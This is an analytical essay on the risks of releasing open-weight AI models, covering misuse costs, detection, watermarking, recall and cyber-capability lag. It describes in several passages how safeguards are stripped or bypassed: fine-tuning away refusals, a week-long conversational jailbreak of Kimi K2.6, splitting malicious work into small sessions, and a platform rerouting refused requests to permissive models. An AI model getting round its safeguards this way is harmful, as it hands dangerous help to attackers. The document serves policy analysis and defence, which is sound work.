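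Their result depends heavily on the assumption that society learns about harms at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this lab learning and contrasts it with learning by doing, where people discover harms only through use, and more use makes discovery more likely.

His model has two periods. In an example with invented numbers, full use of a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but there is a 35% chance that it also does harm of 3 in each. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. The expected harm is 1.05 per period, so nobody should adopt the technology if they can't learn from using it. But full use in the first period reveals whether the harm is real. If society can then stop, trying the technology has an expected value of about 0.54,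 despite a small expected loss in the first period.

If society can't stop using the technology, the same full use is worth about −0.10. But adopting it at about 46% of full scale, and expanding only if no harm appears, is worth about 0.09. Gans finds that irreversibility makes an optimist slow down, while a pessimist may have reason to try a little in order to learn. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he therefore favours small experiments, run while any damage can still be limited, over a pause in AI development.

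The case for early use is strong when people can see the harm and respond to it, but weaker when misuse goes unnoticed. In the two-period example, if nobody can detect the harm, full use in the first period has an expected loss of 0.05 and reveals nothing. When misuse is hard to detect, a lack of reports is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose a published model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and a year passes without a report of serious misuse. The probability of danger falls to about 0.5% if misuse of a dangerous model had a 90% chance of coming to light in that time, but only to about 4.5% if it had a 10% chance.

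If people notice misuse of an open-weight model, it is too late to withdraw the model, but they can still use the evidence to prepare defences and decide whether to release the next one. This is some reason to release models in small steps of ability, so that experience with a weaker model informs the decision about a stronger one.

Laboratory tests can't replace all of this experience. Gans thinks they work best when the thing under study behaves the same way in the laboratory as outside it, as drugs and building materials often do, and less well when the outcome depends on how people respond. Testers can check whether a model can write an attack program, but they will find it much harder to predict how many people will want one or how quickly software companies will react.

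Koh and Sanguanmoo combine learning from use with learning from the passage of time. They consider a regulator that may know less than the firm, and a firm that may care less about harm than society does or gain more from success. The policy with the best guaranteed result is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up by each date and changes as evidence arrives. The firm may go more slowly, and if it does, society is no worse off than if the regulator had chosen the pace.

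A speed limit of this kind is hard to apply to published weights, because the developer can't control how many people use them. It fits a hosted service much better, because the developer can offer the model to a few customers, then to more, and watch for misuse while it can still close accounts or switch the model off. If it publishes the weights only afterwards, it gets some of the learning that Gans values before it gives up recall. But the trial covers only customers who accept the service's rules and safeguards and can't change the weights, so the developer doesn't learn what will happen when other people change them.

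## How cheap is it to misuse a released model?

In the worked example, cutting the number of people who could afford misuse from fifty to five turned a large gain from testing into a small loss. For a real model, that number depends on the costs of obtaining the weights, running the model, removing its safeguards and carrying out the harmful act. These costs differ enormously, so a low figure for one can make misuse look cheaper than it is.

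### Obtaining the weights

Released models are usually free to download, but the largest take a long time. The files for Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, total about 1.56 terabytes, according to AMD (2026), which makes processors that can run the model. They would fit on an ordinary two-terabyte drive and take about 35 hours to download over a home connection of 100 megabits a second. A model with eight billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 4 gigabytes and would download in under six minutes at the same speed.

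### Running the model

The main obstacle to running a large model is memory. A recent laptop can hold the 4-gigabyte model, but Kimi K3 is about 390 times larger. K3 consists mostly of 896 blocks called experts and uses only 16 of them for each token, so computing each token involves about 103 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. AMD explains that this doesn't reduce the memory needed, because different tokens use different experts and all of them have to be ready.

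vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of a widely used free program for running models, gives the smallest hardware that works. K3 barely fits on a single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 processors. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 or more processors, because the model runs more efficiently when spread over many of them. The table adds an intermediate case from vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*.

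| Model | Parameters | Memory | Hardware that can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 8 billion | 4 GB for the weights | A recent laptop |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | About 640 GB in total | 8 Nvidia H200 or 4 B300 processors |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,561 GB for the weights | 8 Nvidia B300, 8 AMD MI355X or 16 Nvidia B200 processors |

Few individuals own such a server, but anyone with a cloud account can rent one. Hyperstack, a processor rental company, reports running K3 for $64 an hour on spot capacity, which is cheaper because the company can reclaim it at short notice. At that rate, a day costs $1,536 and a week costs $10,752.

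Most people would pay a host for each token instead. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens that the model reads and $15 per million that it writes. Text that the service has recently processed and cached costs $0.30 per million tokens.

A long programming job might require the model to read 20 million tokens, 90% of them from the cache, and write one million. Moonshot's service would charge $26.40. On a server rented at $64 an hour, the writing alone would cost about $151 at 118 tokens a second (2.4 hours) or $48 at 370 tokens a second (45 minutes). vLLM measured both speeds for a single user, the faster one with a method that drafts several tokens at once. It used 16 newer processors, so a smaller server might take longer and cost more.

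The host is cheaper because it serves many customers from one copy of the weights, while a lone user pays for a whole server that is mostly idle. But the host can read the requests and close the account. A misuser who wants to avoid that would need to know how to set up the server, and would pay perhaps two to six times as much for this job. The extra hundred dollars or so would hardly deter a serious criminal.

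### Removing the safeguards

The best-known figure for the cost of removing a model's safeguards dates from 2023. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes how researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, for under $200 of computing. That figure excludes the researchers' time and skill, and it is a poor guide to the cost for Kimi K3, which is forty times larger.

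More recent work covers larger models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) covers Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Its software can strip the safeguards from a model of up to about 300 billion parameters on one server with eight Nvidia H100 processors, an older type than the B300. The paper doesn't give a price, but the hardware is available to rent.

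The researchers also measured how much a misuser gains from removing a model's safeguards. They multiplied the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions related to dangerous knowledge by the share of harmful requests it complied with, and called the increase in this score after removal the safety gap. For example, if two models each comply with 10% of harmful requests before removal and 90% afterwards, the gap is 0.56 for a model that answers 70% of the questions correctly and 0.24 for one that answers 30% correctly. In the actual tests, larger models had larger gaps.

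The measure probably overstates how useful the weakest models are. Each question has four possible answers, so a model with no relevant knowledge would still score about 0.25 by guessing if it complied with every request. The difference in usefulness between a small stripped model and a large one may therefore be larger than the difference in their scores.

The very largest models are harder and more expensive to misuse. Dombrowski and colleagues' software can't retrain a model across several servers, and retraining takes more memory than running, so it can't retrain a model of K3's size. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced other free software that can both run the model and train it further. These programs have many legitimate uses, but they also spare a misuser much of the engineering. The misuser would still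 have to pay for the processors and for people who know how to use them.

Most misusers don't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves or pay for the removal, because other people have already shared altered copies. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count thousands of models on Hugging Face with their safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* also cites analyses that found numerous open-weight models altered to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

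### Four tiers of actor

The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai divides people who might misuse a model into four tiers by skill and resources. The first column of the table below summarises Tse and colleagues' definitions, and the other two apply the hardware figures above to each tier.

| Actor | With a model of 8 billion parameters | With a model the size of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users, who rely on published tricks and ready-made tools and don't change the weights | Can run an altered copy on a laptop | Can pay a host by the token, under the host's rules |
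| Skilled developers, who have one server and public tools for fine-tuning | Can alter it and run it | Can run it on a server of the newest type, but would struggle to alter it |
| Professional teams, who can fully retrain a model and build systems around it | Can alter it for many purposes | Can rent several servers, alter it and publish the result |
| Well-resourced actors, whose money, data and computing power are comparable to a developer's | Gain little from their extra resources | Can alter it, add their own data and run many copies |

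Tse and colleagues claim that the largest models are harder to misuse because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. They conclude that the added risk from frontier open-weight models comes mostly from well-resourced actors. This seems right for altering K3, but it seems to understate the risk from running it. A skilled developer could run K3 privately for a day for $1,536, which many people who are not rich could afford.

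The framework also includes a counterargument to its own claim, since one professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users. Tse and colleagues think this interaction between tiers matters more than what any one tier can do alone. If removing the safeguards cost a team $50,000 and a thousand people used the result, that would be $50 per user, and the users wouldn't have to pay even that.

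An altered copy is just as hard to run as the original, however. Someone who downloads a stripped version of K3 benefits from the team's skill but still needs eight B300 processors or their equivalent. People already have the hardware to run a small model, so one published alteration can reach everyone.

People without the necessary hardware have other options. A company with lax rules could host the altered copy and sell access by the token, at close to the price of Moonshot's own service. Someone could also compress the model, but K3 already stores most of its parameters in about half a byte each, so further compression would probably damage it. A team could also use K3's answers to train a smaller model that runs on cheaper machines. The smaller model would gain only part of K3's ability, but that may be enough for some purposes.

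### How the price of a fixed capability changes

The cost of using a given model tends to fall, so all these figures may become outdated. In November 2025, Moonshot AI (2025) cut the prices of Kimi K2 Turbo. The price per million tokens fell from $10 to $8 for text written by the model and from $0.60 to $0.15 for reading cached text. Customers paid 20% to 75% less for the same model, depending on how they used it.

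Better hardware and software also reduce the number of processors or the rented time a model needs. Kimi K2.6 runs on eight H200 processors or four of the newer B300s. The drafting method that vLLM added for K3 roughly triples the model's writing speed for a single user on the same processors, so each token needs about a third of the rented time.

Open weights also allow companies to compete to host the same model. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that this pushes prices towards the cost of computing. The lower price may apply only to slower service. Doubleword's *Kimi K3* page lists the same prices as Moonshot for immediate answers, but half the price for reading new text if the customer can wait up to 24 hours. Someone misusing the model can also get this discount if they don't need answers immediately.

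The price per token can still be a poor guide to the price of completing a task. Between November 2025 and July 2026, the price of text written by Moonshot's newest model rose from $8 for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo to $15 for K3. But a more capable model may complete a task more cheaply because it fails less often. If an older model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds once in twenty attempts, each success costs $20 on average. If a newer model costs $4 per attempt and succeeds half the time, each success costs $8 on average.

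The cost of a success can also rise while the price per token falls. K3 works through a problem in writing before it answers, and the customer pays for that writing too. If the price per token halves but a model writes three times as much for each task, the task costs 50% more. The cost of a success is the more useful measure for misuse, but calculating it requires knowing how often a model succeeds at a harmful task, which price lists don't include.

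### The cost of the harmful act

Someone who has a cheap model with its safeguards removed still has to use it to cause harm, and the cost of doing so depends on how much of the work is done on a computer.

A released model could make cyberattacks cheaper by replacing expert labour. The US standards agency NIST describes a test in which a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack starts from a foothold inside the network and has 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, that labour would cost $2,000. A model that could complete all 32 steps for $50 of computing would remove nearly all of that cost. However, Kimi K3 did significantly worse on this test than the strongest models.

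Once a model can carry out a cyberattack, trying it against another company may cost little more than the tokens. The attacker still has to find a way in, choose targets worth attacking and, if the aim is money, collect it without being caught. Defenders also change their systems. But the attacker needs no rare materials, and a failed attempt doesn't use up laboratory supplies.

A biological attack would require much more physical work. A model can explain and plan, but a person has to obtain materials and equipment and carry out procedures that take practical skill. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would make materials harder to obtain no matter how cheap the model became.

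Suppose a laboratory project costs $200,000 and the model costs $1,000 to run. Making the model free would reduce the total by about half a percent. The model could matter much more by improving the chance of success. If its advice raised that chance from 1% to 2%, the average cost of a success would fall from about $20 million to $10 million. These figures are invented, but they show why a low price for tokens is weak evidence that a biological attack has become cheap. Someone who already worked in an equipped laboratory would also spend less and might need only a missing piece of knowledge.

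### For whom misuse is cheap

*International AI Safety Report 2026* expects that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and is more concerned about highly motivated malicious actors. Nearly anyone with such a motive can afford to misuse a small model, because copies with the safeguards removed are free and a laptop is enough to run them. But small models are also the least useful for misuse, so they fit the condition that misuse is cheap better than the condition that it does serious harm.

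For a model of K3's size, private misuse is cheap for organised criminals, companies and governments, and affordable for a technically skilled individual with a few thousand dollars. An ordinary user can afford to use the model only through a host. The people who can run it privately matter most for cyberattacks, because the model can do much of the expensive work. Far fewer people could misuse it in biology, because even a well-funded group may lack the laboratory skills.

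The number of people who can afford to misuse a released model will rise while copies of it remain in circulation. If a server that costs $64 an hour today costs $6.40 in a few years, a week's private use of K3 will cost about $1,075 instead of $10,752. A developer deciding whether to release a model should therefore estimate how many people will be able to afford to misuse it over all the years that it might still be dangerous.

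## Can misuse be detected, and can a release be undone?

A model that many people can afford to misuse will do less harm if someone notices the misuse and can stop it. In the earlier worked example, preventing 90% of the harm this way removed the case for testing before release. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, though it misses a lot, and can switch the model off. Once a developer publishes the weights, other people have to watch for misuse, and nobody can recall every copy.

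### What a closed service can see

A company that runs a model for its customers handles every request. It knows when each customer opened an account and what email address and network they used. Unless it has promised not to keep prompts and answers, it can read them and compare sessions from different days and accounts. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests, can block an answer before the user sees it. Investigators can then look into the user who made the request.

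Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a large extortion operation, a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that Claude had helped him write. A later report in the series, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development.

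The first of the five began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus with no licensed treatment, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. They were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. A trained refusal alone would have stopped one answer, but Anthropic could also see the account and its connections, which led it from the blocked request to the platform.

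Other kinds of evidence exposed the remaining cases. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using a private email service and rented American servers to hide their location. An application to study orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, came from an account shared by more than a dozen unrelated customers. The account's operators logged in through the same intermediary servers as accounts that Anthropic had already banned. A researcher redesigning toxins used Claude to write quarterly progress reports and asked it to keep the descriptions vague, but the reports still revealed that the work belonged to a national research programme.

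Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports the company as saying that the cases can't show that anyone would use such abilities to build a weapon. The cases strongly suggest that monitoring can uncover worrying research, but they are weak evidence that it has prevented an attack. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that closed services are safer, though its report describes many failures.

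### What closed monitoring misses

The chikungunya platform normally sent its requests through a service that kept no data, so their content could not be reviewed later. Anthropic may have been able to investigate this request only because it arrived by another route. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company keeps customers' data from Claude Fable 5 for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. The company admits that this policy causes real problems with customers, many of whom presumably have legitimate reasons for wanting privacy.

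Banning accounts only briefly slowed the platform's operator, who regained access within days and was using new subscriptions under new identities within weeks. The operator also changed the platform so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models from other companies. Anthropic found that Claude had written much of the code for this because the operator had described the task as reducing unnecessary refusals.

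Dividing a project into harmless-looking pieces can also defeat the safeguards. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian hacker, but refused less consistently when the hacker spread the work over smaller sessions. In a separate criminal operation, attackers stole a customer's access key and used it for about three weeks. Checking the customer's identity wouldn't have helped, because the customer was genuine.

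In biology, a provider that reads everything may still be unable to tell misuse from legitimate research. The classifier let most of the toxin research through, as Anthropic had intended, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons and the same research could lead to painkillers. When the company searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic concludes that advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only to vetted users.

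Whether a reviewer can stop misuse also depends on how quickly it happens. One group of criminals went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A reviewer who reads the logs the next morning may learn who did it, but will be too late to stop it. Biological research takes months, so a reviewer has many more chances to notice misuse.

None of these reports can give a detection rate, since a provider doesn't know how much misuse it has missed. The 832 banned accounts could be most of the accounts criminals were using or a small fraction of them.

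### When the model runs on private hardware

Tse and colleagues point out that a developer that can't see how people use private copies also can't trace a misuse back to its source. Mindgard, a company that tests AI security, took a week to get around Kimi K2.6's restrictions through conversation, and the model then produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for nerve agents. CBS News reports that Mindgard told Moonshot, the model's developer, and had received no reply. A malicious user running K2.6 privately would have had no reason to report the same result to Moonshot.

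A consultant used Claude to build a platform that lets Mali's state intelligence service monitor about 25 million SIM cards without a court order. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which ended Claude's part in the design work. But the ban didn't affect the finished platform, because it runs on models installed on its owner's machines.

Companies that host open-weight models can monitor requests as Anthropic does, but a customer who objects can choose another host or rent a server. Companies that rent out servers can check their customers' identities, but they don't normally inspect what customers do on those servers. A criminal running Kimi K3 would look to them much like a business running it.

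Kembery (2024) argues in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that oversight based on computing power works for large, trackable clusters of processors but is much easier to evade with small models. He is mostly concerned with training models, but the same is true of running them. Running a model the size of K3 privately usually leaves a record of rented hardware, while running an 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop leaves none.

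Websites that distribute models can look for altered copies. CBS News found more than 8,000 on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", meaning stripped of refusals, and the site could count their downloads or remove the most dangerous ones. The count shows that such models are easy to get, but it doesn't measure how many people misuse them. Many users may just want a model that will write violent fiction or discuss security flaws, and a criminal can alter a model without publishing the result.

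### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text a model writes. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible tokens into two equal groups at each step, and the model slightly favours one group. Someone with the key can count the favoured tokens. A 400-token passage by a human would contain about 200 of them, usually give or take 20. Only about one in 30,000 such passages would contain 240 or more by chance, so a model with the watermark probably wrote a passage with that many.

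The program that runs the model does the favouring, so anyone running open weights can leave that step out. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) therefore considers such methods inapplicable to open models. Researchers have instead tried to train the pattern into the weights, where it has to survive users' changes to the model. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) identifies four common changes: storing the weights less precisely, removing some of them, merging them with another model's, and fine-tuning.

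These changes can damage a watermark even when nobody is trying to remove it. Merging has proved surprisingly destructive. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* presents what it describes as the first watermark designed to survive merging. *OpenStamp* (2026) tested deliberate removal by training the seven-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B on up to about 60 million more tokens of web text. Anyone able to fine-tune the model at all could easily do that much training. The researchers measured how much watermarked text a detector could still catch if it wrongly flagged 1% of other text. Every watermark weakened, though the paper's own method held up best.

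A false-positive rate of 1% is also too high for checking large amounts of text. If 1,000 posts in a million came from the model and the detector caught 90% of them, it would correctly flag 900 posts and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about 8% of the flagged posts would be the model's. A stricter detector would wrongly flag fewer posts but miss more of the model's text.

A fingerprint identifies the model rather than its text, for example by a pattern in the weights or a distinctive answer to a secret question. It could show that a company is selling access to an altered copy of a model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares such methods to fingerprints in criminal forensics, which are useful even though a careful criminal can avoid leaving any. According to the paper, the main obstacle is getting the websites that distribute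 models to adopt them.

Even a perfect watermark would identify only the model that wrote a text, not the person who ran it, and investigators can check for a watermark only if they have the text. Propaganda and fraudulent messages have to reach other people to do harm, so investigators can collect them. But advice about a laboratory procedure may never leave the computer that produced it, so watermarks are much less useful against biological weapons.

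### Detecting the harmful act

Defenders can also look for the attack itself, for instance by using security software to spot intruders in a network or by screening DNA orders. These defences work equally well whether the attacker used an open model, a closed model or no model.

AI can make them less effective, however. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malicious software. If they did, the agents rewrote the software until it was no longer detected. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that were at least potential targets. The group was using Claude, so Anthropic could see what it was doing and eventually ban it. If the group had used a private model, the organisations it attacked would have had to discover it themselves.

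DNA screening can stop only people who need to order DNA. In the bird flu case, the researcher's files suggested that the group probably already had samples of the virus. Such a laboratory might still need to buy short pieces of DNA to alter a virus, but it wouldn't have to order the whole genome. Biological attacks can also be hard to recognize. Chikungunya circulates naturally, so investigators would struggle to tell a deliberate release from an ordinary outbreak.

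### Withdrawing or repairing a closed model

Detecting misuse reduces harm only if someone can act on it. Undoing a release can mean withdrawing the model so people can no longer use it, repairing it so it stops helping with something harmful, or reversing harm that has already happened. The provider of a closed service can do the first two.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to make either model available to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers.

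The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one instance, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the fix, a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Every customer got the repaired version and had no way to keep the old one.

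It is less clear that the shutdown was necessary. When Anthropic tested less capable models, some, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. The company objected that one narrow flaw did not justify withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people. The power to withdraw a model can also be abused, and it worries customers who depend on a foreign company. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. Whether or not the decision was wise, a single order to one company stopped everyone from using both models.

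### What happens to published weights

A similar order about an open-weight model could make the developer take down its files and stop offering the model on its service. Hugging Face could remove its copy, and hosting companies could stop selling access. None of them could delete the copies others had already downloaded. If 10,000 people had the model and 99% deleted it on request, 100 copies would remain, and any one of them could supply new users. The people most likely to ignore the request are those who want to misuse the model.

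Taking the files down can still help. The UK AI Security Institute thinks this can slow a model's spread, and that the developer can speed up the decline in its use by offering a safer replacement. Withdrawing the model early would stop more people from getting a copy, though perhaps not the best-equipped ones. Kimi K3 takes more than a day to download over an ordinary home connection, but only about 21 minutes over a data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second.

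Repairs are voluntary for the same reason. Tse and colleagues note that a developer's corrected version reaches only the people who choose to install it. A hospital that uses an open-weight model will probably want a version that is harder to manipulate, but a criminal who likes what the old version does will keep it. Voluntary repairs are therefore much better at preventing accidents than misuse.

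Meta tried to withdraw a language model's weights in 2023 and failed. That February it announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which each downloader can also supply the file to others. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but there was no central server to shut down. Within weeks, programmers had the smaller versions running on laptops. In July, Meta itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

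Meta vetted the people who received LLaMA, but a single leak was enough to put the weights beyond its control. A developer that gives weights to hundreds of approved testers therefore shouldn't count on being able to recall the weights. But LLaMA was weak by today's standards, so the leak is much better evidence about whether a developer can recall a model than about how much harm follows when it can't.

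### Do old models stop mattering?

One reply is that a developer may not need to recall a model, because it will become less dangerous over time. Software companies fix the vulnerabilities it can find, defenders get better tools, and newer models replace it. An AI system that could break into most company networks in 2026 might get into very few in 2030.

But the cost of running a given model also tends to fall, so more people can afford to misuse it. If the number of misusers grows by 50% a year while the harm each one does falls by 40%, the total harm falls by 10% a year, since 1.5 × 0.6 is 0.9. If those rates held, the model would do ten times as much harm over its whole life as in its first year. If better defences cut the harm per misuser by two thirds each year, the lifetime total would be twice the first year's harm. If they cut it by 20%, the total would grow every year.

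These rates are invented, but they show that being able to withdraw a model matters more when defences improve slowly. Withdrawing it after one year would prevent nine tenths of the lifetime harm with the slowly improving defences and half with the faster ones. The reply is therefore strongest where defenders improve quickly. It fits cyberattacks better than biology, where a model's knowledge of a virus may stay accurate for decades and developing a treatment can take years.

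Even in cybersecurity, many owners leave their systems unpatched. Anthropic found criminals using AI to search the internet for machines with flaws for which the manufacturers had already released fixes. Publishing a fix may help such criminals at first, because it shows them where to look.

### Can a closed model escape too?

Another reply is that keeping weights closed gives developers a false sense of control, since someone may steal or leak them. In October 2022 NovelAI, a company that sells AI writing and image tools, confirmed a break-in, and the weights of its private image model spread through BitTorrent. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked the weights of an unpublished Mistral language model. Leaked copies are as hard to recall as copies of an open-weight model. Other thefts may have stayed secret, since a government that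 stole weights would have good reason not to reveal it.

The risk of theft makes keeping a model's weights private less valuable, but not worthless. If there were a 5% chance each year that someone stole the weights and published them, the developer would still have a 77% chance of controlling them after five years, and defenders would have had that time to prepare. A government that stole the weights might also keep them to itself, which would be serious but would put the model in far fewer hands than open publication.

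A competitor can also copy some of a closed model's abilities by training its own model on the closed model's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic accuses Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models. If the accusation is true, those companies would keep the copied abilities even if Anthropic switched Claude off. Suspending a closed model therefore stops people from using it, but other models may still have some of its abilities.

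### Why a pathogen is harder to undo than a software flaw

The harm is the hardest thing to reverse, and how hard depends on the kind of attack. If an attack exploits a software flaw, the company that makes the software can usually correct it. One fix can go out to millions of machines, often within days, and protect each of them against that attack. Victims may be able to restore damaged files from a backup.

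Some harm from cyberattacks is permanent. The Russian group that Anthropic describes took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. The agency can patch its systems, but the thieves will still have the records. A patch also can't help a patient who has died because an attack shut down a hospital's systems.

A pathogen that spreads between people copies itself, and no owner can send out a correction. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to more than a thousand new cases in the tenth round of infection. Health officials can trace contacts and isolate patients. Scientists may eventually develop a vaccine, but somebody has to manufacture it and give it to people one at a time while the pathogen keeps spreading and perhaps changing. Toxins don't spread from person to person, so a toxin attack is easier to contain, though it can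 still kill.

Someone has to detect a pandemic pathogen during the months when its makers are writing the plan, obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work, because a response after release can only limit the damage. Anthropic found the chikungunya project through a grant application. If the applicants had written it with an open-weight model on their own computer, the first outsiders able to notice might have been a funding body, a DNA supplier or a doctor.

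## How much harm could today's open-weight models do?

The worked example assumed that everyone who misused a dangerous model did harm of 100, which was an arbitrary number. Evidence about the real number comes from tests of what a model can do, trials of whether people do better with it than without it (uplift), and attacks that have already happened. These kinds of evidence are easy to confuse. A model may pass a hacking test without helping a professional criminal do anything they couldn't already do, and criminals may do a lot of damage with a model that scores badly.

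### How far behind the closed models?

People usually describe how capable open-weight models are by how many months they trail the best closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, treats this lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to fix their systems before anyone can download a model with similar abilities but without the safeguards.

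AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which were both candidates for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when they were released. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person with little security knowledge, and eight usually require someone with ten years' experience. AISI then counted the months between each model's release and the release of closed models with a similar success rate.

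It also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network with a 32-step attack mentioned earlier in the discussion of costs, and compared how many steps the models completed.

AISI concludes that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro are 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The 4-to-7-month estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new.

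The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested GLM-5.2 separately. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that the model matches the same closed rival on hacking but has a longer lag across all subjects. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that NIST later estimated the lag of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

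| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
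| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| NIST, hacking | GLM-5.3 | Leading US models | About 4 months |

The figure for all subjects agrees with AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which in December 2025 used outside data to estimate the general lag at four to eight months. Any such estimate depends on the choice of test. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at programming, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI had written itself, and which therefore couldn't have been in GLM-5.2's training data.

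Closed models have been improving so fast that an open model only a few months behind can also be much less capable. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's model reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

The two institutes also used ExploitBench, a public test of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into an exploit, meaning a working attack. The most serious result is code execution, which lets the attacker run any command on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models averaged 20.

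In July AISI warned that its estimate couldn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3, released a month later, seems to have repeated part of that jump. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own ExploitBench results, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none.

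Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but NIST's estimate of about four months supports the same conclusion. The result doesn't mean that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview at everything. Anthropic found a success rate of about 14% for Mythos Preview, far below the 20 out of 41 that the two government institutes found for the strongest models, so the testers must have set up ExploitBench differently or tested different models. Comparing models within one tester's results is therefore more reliable than comparing them across two testers' results.

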